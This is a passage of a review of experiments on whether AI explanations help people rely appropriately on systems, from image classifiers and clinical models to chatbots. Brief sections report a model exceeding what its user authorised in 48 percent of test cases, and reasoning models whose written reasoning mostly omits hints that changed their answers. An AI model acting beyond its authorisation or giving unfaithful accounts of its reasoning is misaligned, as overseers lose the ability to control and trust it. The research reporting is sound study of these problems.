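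The test resembles Kayande's use of new donors, since the grandmasters had to apply what they had learned to new positions. But only four took part, and no comparison group practised on similar positions without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also counted a move as correct when it matched AlphaZero's. This is a reasonable proxy for the right move in chess, because a program that reliably beats the best players makes good moves.

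## Experiments on trust when a system is wrong or biased

The grandmasters could safely learn from AlphaZero because its moves were better than theirs. Users of less reliable systems also need to know when to ignore the advice. Many advocates of explanations expect them to help, because users can reject a recommendation if they see that the reason for it is bad. Researchers test this by building a fault into a system, or by choosing cases that it gets wrong, and then checking whether explanations help people notice.

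### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known favourable result comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which all the wolves but none of the huskies stood in snow. On 60 more photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

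The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were right, and the two wrong answers were for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

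These students were unusually well prepared because they had all taken a graduate course in machine learning and knew that classifiers can learn accidental patterns. Snow is easy to recognise and plainly irrelevant to an animal's species, and 12 students suspected that the classifier was using it before they saw any explanation. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from a second look.

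The test also lacked a good classifier for comparison, so we can't tell whether the explanations made students more discerning or merely more suspicious of any classifier. When Adebayo and colleagues planted less obvious shortcuts, explanations made people only slightly less willing to recommend a faulty model.

In a less famous experiment in the same paper, crowdworkers compared a better classifier with a worse one. Both sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The worse one had learned from incidental features of its training data, such as authors' names and message headers. It scored 94.0 percent on held-back messages but only 57.3 percent on websites that the researchers had collected separately. The researchers had removed many of the incidental features before training the better one, which scored 88.6 percent on the messages and 69.0 percent on the websites. The worse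 classifier therefore did better on the held-back messages, but most workers who saw explanations of how each classifier sorted a few documents chose the better one.

These workers needed no training in machine learning, but they knew enough about religion to see that an author's name is not evidence of atheism. They could also compare two models side by side, which a loan officer with only one credit system can't do.

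### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers of medical AI to make their models' logic transparent enough for clinicians to review. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians catch bias through such a review in a randomised study in *JAMA* in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* summarises the study.

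The researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. They assessed two patients without help and six with an AI model that scored each possible cause from 0 to 100.

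The model was reasonably accurate for three of the six patients and biased for the other three. According to the trial's registration, reproduced on Syfrah, each clinician saw a model with one of three biases. One model always gave pneumonia a high score if the patient was 80 or older. Another did the same for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and the third did so for COPD if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Scores for the other two causes were normal.

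Half of the clinicians saw only the scores. The other half also saw a saliency map, displayed as a heatmap over the X-ray, whenever a score exceeded 50. Without any AI, clinicians were right in 73.0 percent of their assessments, and the model changed this as follows:

| Model | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | None | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
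| Reasonably accurate | Heatmap | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased | None | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model lowered accuracy far more than the accurate model raised it. The 11.3-point drop covers all three possible causes, but each biased model was wrong about only one, so accuracy on that cause probably fell further.

With heatmaps, the loss was about 2.3 points smaller, but this difference could be due to chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). An improvement of 7.2 points would undo more than half of the loss, so the study does not prove that heatmaps are useless. However, a hospital or regulator could not depend on them as a safeguard.

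The heatmaps showed that something was wrong. For the model biased by age, they highlighted the collarbones and vertebrae, where bone density indicates age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

Jabbour says a clinician must understand what a heatmap communicates as well as the heatmap itself. A coloured patch over the spine shows where the model found something but not what it found. To interpret it, a clinician must know that an X-ray reveals a patient's age and that a model might use age as a shortcut. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The students in the wolf and husky experiment had taken a course that prepared them for such faults.

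The biased scores were also believable. It is reasonable to suspect pneumonia in an 85-year-old with respiratory failure, and the model gave sensible scores for the other two causes. A clinician who compared the scores with their own impression of the patient would often have found nothing odd.

Explanations may add little for specialists even when nobody has tampered with the model. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 percent accurate alone, 87.7 percent accurate with the model's prediction and 88.5 percent accurate when they also saw a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant.

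### Accepting right and wrong advice

An explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice will help when the advice is right and hurt when it is wrong. In many experiments, the system is much more accurate than the participants, so the benefit is bound to be larger. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help but the system alone would have done better. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1 percent accuracy on their own and 74.6 percent with the system, which scored 87.0 percent by itself. Participants in such a study could improve by accepting more advice, even if they understood none of it.

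Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The system was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Some saw the system's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. Explanations for reviews highlighted influential words or a persuasive passage, and those for LSAT questions were short written arguments.

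On all three tasks, people with the system's help outperformed both people alone and the system alone. For beer reviews, accuracy was 82 percent for people alone, 84 percent for the system and 89 percent for people who saw the system's answer and confidence. When people also saw an explanation, accuracy was 88 percent. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the confidence score.

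The average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the system's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the answer was right and lower it when the answer was wrong. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy even when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the system's mistakes on those reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

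They also tried having the system show the best evidence for a second answer when its confidence was low. This is somewhat like what Miller proposes, although the system still recommended one of the two. People then agreed less often with answers the system was unsure of, but their final decisions were no more accurate, because those who doubted the system's answer still had to find the right one.

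In some versions, one of the researchers chose the highlighted passages by hand. These better explanations did not significantly improve accuracy either, but participants liked them. On beer reviews, 70 percent found the system's assistance useful with hand-picked explanations, compared with 57 percent with only a confidence score.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely examine each explanation. Instead, people form a general opinion of the system's competence, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that opinion. If so, designers need to change when and how people receive the advice, as well as what the explanation contains.

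An experiment with 199 people tested cognitive forcing functions, which are measures meant to interrupt snap judgements. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and listed the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour for each, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

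Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to decide before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The results below are for the first step, choosing which ingredient to remove:

| Condition | Correct, all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
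| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing design | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw its suggestion still did much better than people who used a forcing design.

Forcing also didn't improve accuracy across all meals. The AI was wrong about a quarter of them, so the figures imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from roughly 72 to 67 percent. People who stopped to think rejected some good suggestions along with the bad. A hospital might accept that tradeoff if following a wrong suggestion is much more dangerous than ignoring a right one, but a shop choosing which products to display probably wouldn't.

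Participants least liked the designs that worked best, a pattern that Miller also reports. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction may therefore pick one that encourages overreliance. On the full task, which included finding the best replacement, forcing raised accuracy when the AI was wrong from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among other people, the increase from 3 to 6 percent was not significant.

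Raees and Papangelis found that experiments on reliance also normally have people decide before they see the advice. If deciding first makes people think harder, these experiments may underestimate overreliance in workplaces where the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice about effort. In simplified form, a person will check the advice if

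(accuracy with checking − accuracy without checking) × reward > effort of checking

The study tested this idea with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80 percent of the time, so a participant who always accepted its answer would be right in 80 percent of cases, while one who corrected every mistake would always be right. Perfect checking would therefore add an average of 10 cents per maze if a correct answer earned 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent if it earned 1 cent. Few people would trace a long path through a maze for a fifth of a cent.

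In the first of five studies, 340 people solved mazes measuring 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Half saw only the exit the AI suggested, and the other half also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Showing the path did not clearly change overreliance on small and medium mazes. On large mazes, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy, because tracing a drawn path takes much less work than solving the maze.

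The second study replaced the drawing with a list of directions such as "left, up, right", which contains the same information but is tedious to follow. People who received the list overrelied more than people who saw the drawing, and about as much as people who had no explanation. In a small third study, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

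The last two studies looked at the value of checking. Overreliance fell when the reward for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. People also placed a higher monetary value on the AI's help when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

The effort of checking accounts for much of the disagreement between experiments:

| Task | Effort to solve alone | What the explanation offers | Effect on overreliance |
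|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | Low | A path that is easy to check | None found |
| Large maze | High | A path that is easy to check | Lower |
| Large maze | High | Directions that are tedious to check | None found |
| LSAT question | Fairly high | An argument that takes thought to assess | Higher |
| Chest X-ray with a biased model | High | A heatmap that doesn't settle the diagnosis | No significant change |

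On an LSAT question, assessing the explanation's argument takes about as much thought as answering the question, so the explanation saves little work. Forcing functions make it less convenient to accept advice without thinking. A person who has already worked out an answer has little to gain from accepting advice that way.

Effort does not fully explain overreliance. The theory predicts that an explanation that saves no work will leave overreliance unchanged, but the LSAT arguments increased it, perhaps because they were persuasive in their own right. The heatmaps are also quick to look at, yet they did not reliably keep the clinicians from overrelying on the AI.

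The mazes also met Fok and Weld's condition about verification, because people could check an answer quickly and conclusively by looking at the path. Loan officers can't check whether a borrower will repay by reading a credit system's reasons, and finding out more might take an hour of phone calls. A bank that wants its officers to catch mistakes could therefore give them quick access to evidence about repayment and more time for difficult applications.

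### Discriminatory advice

A system can be biased against a group without any single recommendation looking wrong. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people correct this kind of bias. They asked 600 lay participants to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer for each biography, and its six mistakes all followed gender stereotypes. It labelled three women who were professors as teachers, and three men who were teachers as professors.

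One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" and "students", and a third also saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "she". The explanations were faithful because the researchers had trained two models on different vocabularies. They selected biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so every group received the same recommendations, including the same errors.

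Participants nevertheless rated the model that used job-related words as fairer (3.53 on a five-point scale) than the one that used gendered words (2.54). The first model appeared to ignore gender but still produced discriminatory results, so cherry-picked explanations can make a discriminatory system look fair.

People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52 percent of recommendations, while those who gave the highest overrode 31 percent. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article, Gallaga reports that gendered explanations raised the override rate by 4.5 percentage points compared with job-related ones, but the additional overrides were no more accurate. Overall accuracy was 59 percent without explanations, 57 percent with job-related explanations and 58 percent with gendered ones, and the differences were not significant.

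In the set of biographies, the system labelled six of the women as teachers, but only three of them were. A participant who learned that the system used gender had a reason to distrust all six recommendations, but still could not tell which three were wrong. To do that, they had to recognise a professor from the text, and the highlighted gender words did not help.

Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3 percent of women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9 percent of men professors. Gendered explanations reduced this gap from about 19 percentage points to 9.7, while job-related explanations widened it.

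Suppose there are 100 women professors and 100 men professors. At the error rates without explanations, participants would mislabel about 41 women and 22 men, or 63 people in all. If they then mislabelled five fewer women and five more men, the gap would fall from 19 to 9, but the total would still be 63. Someone who thinks errors should fall equally on both groups would call that progress, but it would be worse for the five men and would not mean that participants had learned to identify the system's mistakes.

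People also differ about what counts as unfair, so whether they object when an explanation shows that a model uses race depends on their prior views. *Explaining Models* (2019) found that explanations showing how strongly a decision depended on one feature best exposed that feature's unequal effects, but only for participants who already thought using the feature was unfair. Participants who generally trusted machine learning to make fair decisions thought a model even fairer after reading an explanation of how it worked as a whole.

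Designers can also state the bias outright. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole. The researchers took criminal histories from US records and created versions of each for Black and white men and women, so differences in criminal history could not explain why a participant treated the groups differently.

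Each participant made decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a display of how ethnically biased the model supposedly was. Decisions made with the display showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than unaided decisions. But the recommendations were balanced between right and wrong answers and may have made decisions fairer even without the display. Adding the display to the recommendations, the more informative comparison, improved fairness only marginally.

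The bias figures also came from a random number generator, so they could not help participants identify which recommendations to reject. If the display had an effect of its own, it probably reminded participants to be careful about ethnicity. Such a reminder might be useful and would be easy to add, but users who see many warnings may learn to ignore them, particularly if the warnings are unrelated to the model's actual errors.

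### What pooled results can hide

Because results vary so much between experiments, researchers also combine them. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a meta-study by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), which implies that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most experiments. This matches the results for neurosurgeons and beer reviews, but a pooled result of "no effect" can have several causes.

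Studies use different comparisons. The neurosurgeons' accuracy was 6.0 points higher with a prediction and a heatmap than when they worked alone, but the heatmap accounted for only 0.8 of those points. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants who used a conventional clinical rule detected 10 percent of the infected patients, and those with AI advice detected 60 to 62 percent. However, participants who saw only figures about the AI's performance did about as well as those who saw explanations of its advice. A reviewer who compared explained advice with no AI would attribute the benefit of the advice to the explanation.

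The experiments also measure different outcomes. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* notes that researchers with similar goals evaluate explanations by different methods. In one experiment in the medical imaging review, 118 non-experts understood, trusted and liked counterfactual explanations more than either of two kinds of feature attribution. That is a success if the aim is satisfaction, but it does not show that people make better decisions. The review rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, so pooling their results would mostly combine weak evidence.

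Averaging results across experiments can also hide the effect of task difficulty. If one experiment uses small mazes and another uses large ones, the combined effect doesn't describe either. A designer who knows only that explanations reduce overreliance "slightly" on average can't tell whether they will help with a particular task.

Even identical behaviour can produce opposite results. Suppose that, without explanations, people accept 90 percent of a system's right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones. Explanations raise these figures to 95 and 70 percent. Suppose also that each question has two possible answers, so that anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one. The effect on 100 decisions then depends on the system's accuracy:

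| System's accuracy | Right decisions without explanations | Right decisions with explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74 | 69 | −5 |
| 80% | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| 95% | 88 | About 92 | About +4 |

Explanations made people less critical in all three experiments, but the harm was visible only where the system was often wrong. A meta-analysis of these experiments would find an average change close to zero, which might be mistaken for evidence that explanations have no effect. Researchers can avoid this mistake by reporting results separately for right and wrong advice, as Bansal and colleagues and Buçinca and colleagues did.

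## Experiments with language models that explain themselves

A credit system only scores loan applications, but a chatbot built on a large language model (a neural network that generates text) may explain mortgage law to one user and a rash to the next. Because the chatbot has no single domain, its model–domain gap differs from topic to topic. The gap can also differ between two questions that look almost the same, which makes it hard for users to form an accurate mental model of what the chatbot can do.

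A chatbot generates its explanation as text, just as it generates its answer, whereas LIME and SHAP calculate an explanation by testing how a model responds to different inputs. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a chatbot's explanation gives reasons why the answer is correct, which may not be the reasons the model produced it.

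### What readers can tell from an answer

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and the options with higher probabilities are more often right. Chatbots don't normally display these numbers, so readers have to judge an answer by its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well readers do this.

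GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

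Steyvers and colleagues also measured calibration, which is whether answers that someone rates as 90 percent likely to be right are in fact right 90 percent of the time. They sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a reader is 90 percent confident in 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50 percent confident in another 40, of which 20 are right. The reader's confidence is off by 30 percentage points in the first group and by none in the second, so the error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

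The readers' calibration error was much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions the main cause was overconfidence. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this overconfidence, because the researchers included many that the models were unsure about. The models therefore got only 50 to 63 percent right, and a reader used to a more accurate chatbot would expect better. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

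In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The median length was 115 words for GPT-3.5's long explanations and 34 for its short ones. A third version contained only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

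Readers responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's probability, readers were better calibrated and better at recognising wrong answers, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who chose a different answer from the model's were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. They may have known that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know the right one. A warning would be more useful to someone who could look up the answer.

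### Generalising from one answer to the next

Nobody can test a chatbot on every question, so users draw conclusions from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) show in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* how this can make a more capable model less reliable in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user asks the first model 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. Another user sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, and asks it 100 questions of each of the three types, getting 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

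To find out how people generalise, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to. They then trained BERT, a small language model, on the results, and it predicted with an AUC of 0.81 which pairs would change people's beliefs. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways. BERT predicted, for example, that a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change their expectations.

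Many of these expectations would be reasonable of a human expert. Someone who can solve a problem in economics can usually do basic arithmetic. But Llama 2, an older model from Meta, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed a plain arithmetic question. It also tracked the positions of football players through a series of swaps, but failed a nearly identical puzzle.

Vafa and colleagues then scored how well people's expectations fitted eight models. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that it will. The score is

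*y* × *b* + *α* × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

where *α* is the weight on wrong answers. An *α* of 1 represents a user who relies on the model when they are at least 50 percent sure of it, and an *α* of 99 represents one who has to be 99 percent sure.

| Model | Score for a user who needs 50% confidence | Score for a user who needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
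| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models for the first user and the worst for the second. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can perform worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people trust them with too much.

The figures support a weaker conclusion. The researchers divided each total by the highest score possible for that model. When *α* is 99, right answers hardly count, and the result is close to the average doubt people had about the questions the model got wrong, so a model gets no credit for making fewer mistakes. The last column therefore suggests that people would be slightly less suspicious of GPT-4's mistakes than of Alpaca's, but not that they would encounter more mistakes from GPT-4. BERT also predicted the beliefs behind these scores, which were not the beliefs of people deciding whether to use a particular model.

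### Why one mental model of "AI" misleads

Users may also generalise from one chatbot to another, although chatbots differ greatly in what they do when they lack an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it guesses rather than declining. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). The lowest rates in its *All evaluations* were 1 percent for MiniCPM5-1B, 12 percent for G9v3-3B and 13 percent for G9v3-39A5B.

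Suppose two chatbots each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses wrongly on 54 percent of the other 40, or about 22 questions, and declines to answer the rest, so only about three in four of its answers are right. The second guesses wrongly on 13 percent, or about five, so more than nine in ten of its answers are right. A user who has learned from the second chatbot how far to trust an answer will trust the first one too much.

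A model's guessing rate doesn't measure its accuracy. The model with the lowest rate, MiniCPM5-1B, is very small. The most accurate model in the same list, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67 percent of the questions correctly but was not among the three that guessed least. A user needs to know how often a chatbot answers correctly and how often it guesses when it doesn't have the answer.

Both figures can change quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the first results on this benchmark despite a high hallucination rate, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, the hallucination rate fell from 60 to 54 percent and accuracy rose by 8 points, Artificial Analysis reports. After such an update, what users have learned about a system's errors can be out of date. Comparisons over time are rough, however,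 because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October.

Models also differ when they work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond what its user has authorised when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. What a user had learned about how closely to supervise one of these models would be a poor guide to supervising the other. OpenAI didn't test users, so the result doesn't show whether they notice the difference.

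### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested which parts of a chatbot's response help people recognise a wrong answer. Each of the 308 participants answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Some of its responses included an explanation, some included links to three sources, and some included both.

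| Theta's response | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification at 5.52 when the explanation supported a right answer and 5.51 when it supported a wrong one. Sources helped in both cases, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but didn't open any. Careful people probably open sources more often, which may explain part of that difference.

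The best format depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Assuming people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would get more answers right with sources alone than with sources and an explanation only if the chatbot was right less than about 57 percent of the time. With a chatbot that was right 90 percent of the time, they would get about 74 percent right with sources and an explanation, and 69 percent with sources alone. If they accepted every answer, they would get 90 percent right.

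The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. But chatbots have cited sources elsewhere that don't support their statements or don't exist, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources could make a wrong answer look more credible.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to the one about Brazil, more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3 percent of those with a consistent one. Contradictions therefore made some people suspicious, but most still accepted the answer. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions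 may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Whether the explanation matches the model's reasoning

Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while they used ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses at least partly explained how it had reached its answers, especially when it cited sources or set out a calculation step by step. Three others, who knew a lot about language models, rejected this idea.

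Kim and colleagues' study materials show why such scepticism is reasonable. To get explanations for Theta's wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT why each wrong answer was correct. They had chosen the answers themselves, so the explanations couldn't describe how ChatGPT had arrived at them. Even so, the explanations were similar to those ChatGPT wrote when asked the questions in the ordinary way.

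Steyvers and colleagues also told the models how sure to sound. One physics question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the right answer was that they then have the same velocity. GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions when told to sound unsure, but gave reasons for the same answer without that doubt when told to sound sure. A model can therefore write plausible reasons on request, although this doesn't establish how often its ordinary explanations are unfaithful.

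Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested faithfulness more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 percent. Both models are now old. Written reasoning may also be more informative on harder problems, where a model needs the written steps to reach an answer.

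Another approach is to examine a model's internal activity, the numbers its network calculates as it generates text. According to Anthropic's research index, *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to answer questions about their own internal activity in plain language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a later method that turns Claude's internal activity into text. A 2025 study listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* also found some evidence of introspection, the ability of a model to report on its own internal states.

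These translations are generated text, so researchers have to check their accuracy too. Fok and Weld's argument about faithfulness also implies that even a perfect translation would be of little help to someone who only wants to check one answer. It might reveal that a chatbot had the wrong figure for Brazil's population, but the user could find that out more easily from a reliable source.

### Knowing how a writing assistant works

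In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who understand how a language model works supervise it better. The 48 participants, who had little experience of AI writing assistants, wrote a cover letter with an assistant that offered up to five ways to continue the text whenever they pressed a key. The researchers arranged for two of every five suggestions to contain a spelling or grammar mistake.

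Half of the participants watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it generated and filtered its suggestions. The longer video improved understanding. In a quiz afterwards, 79 percent of those who saw it knew that the assistant filtered its suggestions, compared with 21 percent of the other group.

But the group that understood the assistant better wrote letters with more mistakes. They accepted 0.011 flawed suggestions per word, compared with 0.006 in the other group, or about three versus two in a 300-word letter. Of the suggestions they accepted, 22.6 percent were flawed, compared with 14.6 percent in the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant. Both groups did much better than random choice, which would have made about 40 percent of their accepted suggestions flawed. The groups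 edited suggestions about equally often, and their letters were similar in relevance, clarity and tone.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent and so encouraged too much trust. The evidence is weak. Their pilot study of eight people found the opposite, with flawed suggestions making up 11 percent of those accepted by people who had learned how the assistant worked and 22 percent of those accepted by the other group. In the main study, only 42 percent of the participants who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67 percent of the others. When the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in flawed suggestions per word was no longer significant.

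The study gives a reason to doubt that teaching people how a system works will help them catch its mistakes. The longer video explained where the suggestions came from, but writers also have to read each suggestion carefully enough to notice any errors.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

The researchers mostly chose the questions or the suggestions in these experiments, but in ordinary use people also decide what to tell a chatbot and when to stop asking. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of use with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. They then chose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

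Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, and four others listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models almost always named a relevant condition. Much of that ability disappeared when people used them:

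| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | Under 35% | Under 35% | Under 35% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the people with chatbots. When choosing what to do, participants were right about 43 percent of the time, with no significant difference between those who had a chatbot and those who didn't. The models alone were right 56.3 percent of the time on average.

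The first loss occurred when people described their symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. A patient may not realise that a stiff neck is worth mentioning, whereas a doctor knows to ask about it. This user–domain gap affects the quality of the model's advice because the model has only the user's description.

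The second loss occurred when people chose among the model's suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, so they picked out the relevant ones only slightly better than chance.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Each user could reasonably have formed a mental model of the chatbot that was wrong about the other's conversation.

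Medical training does not always prevent such losses. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

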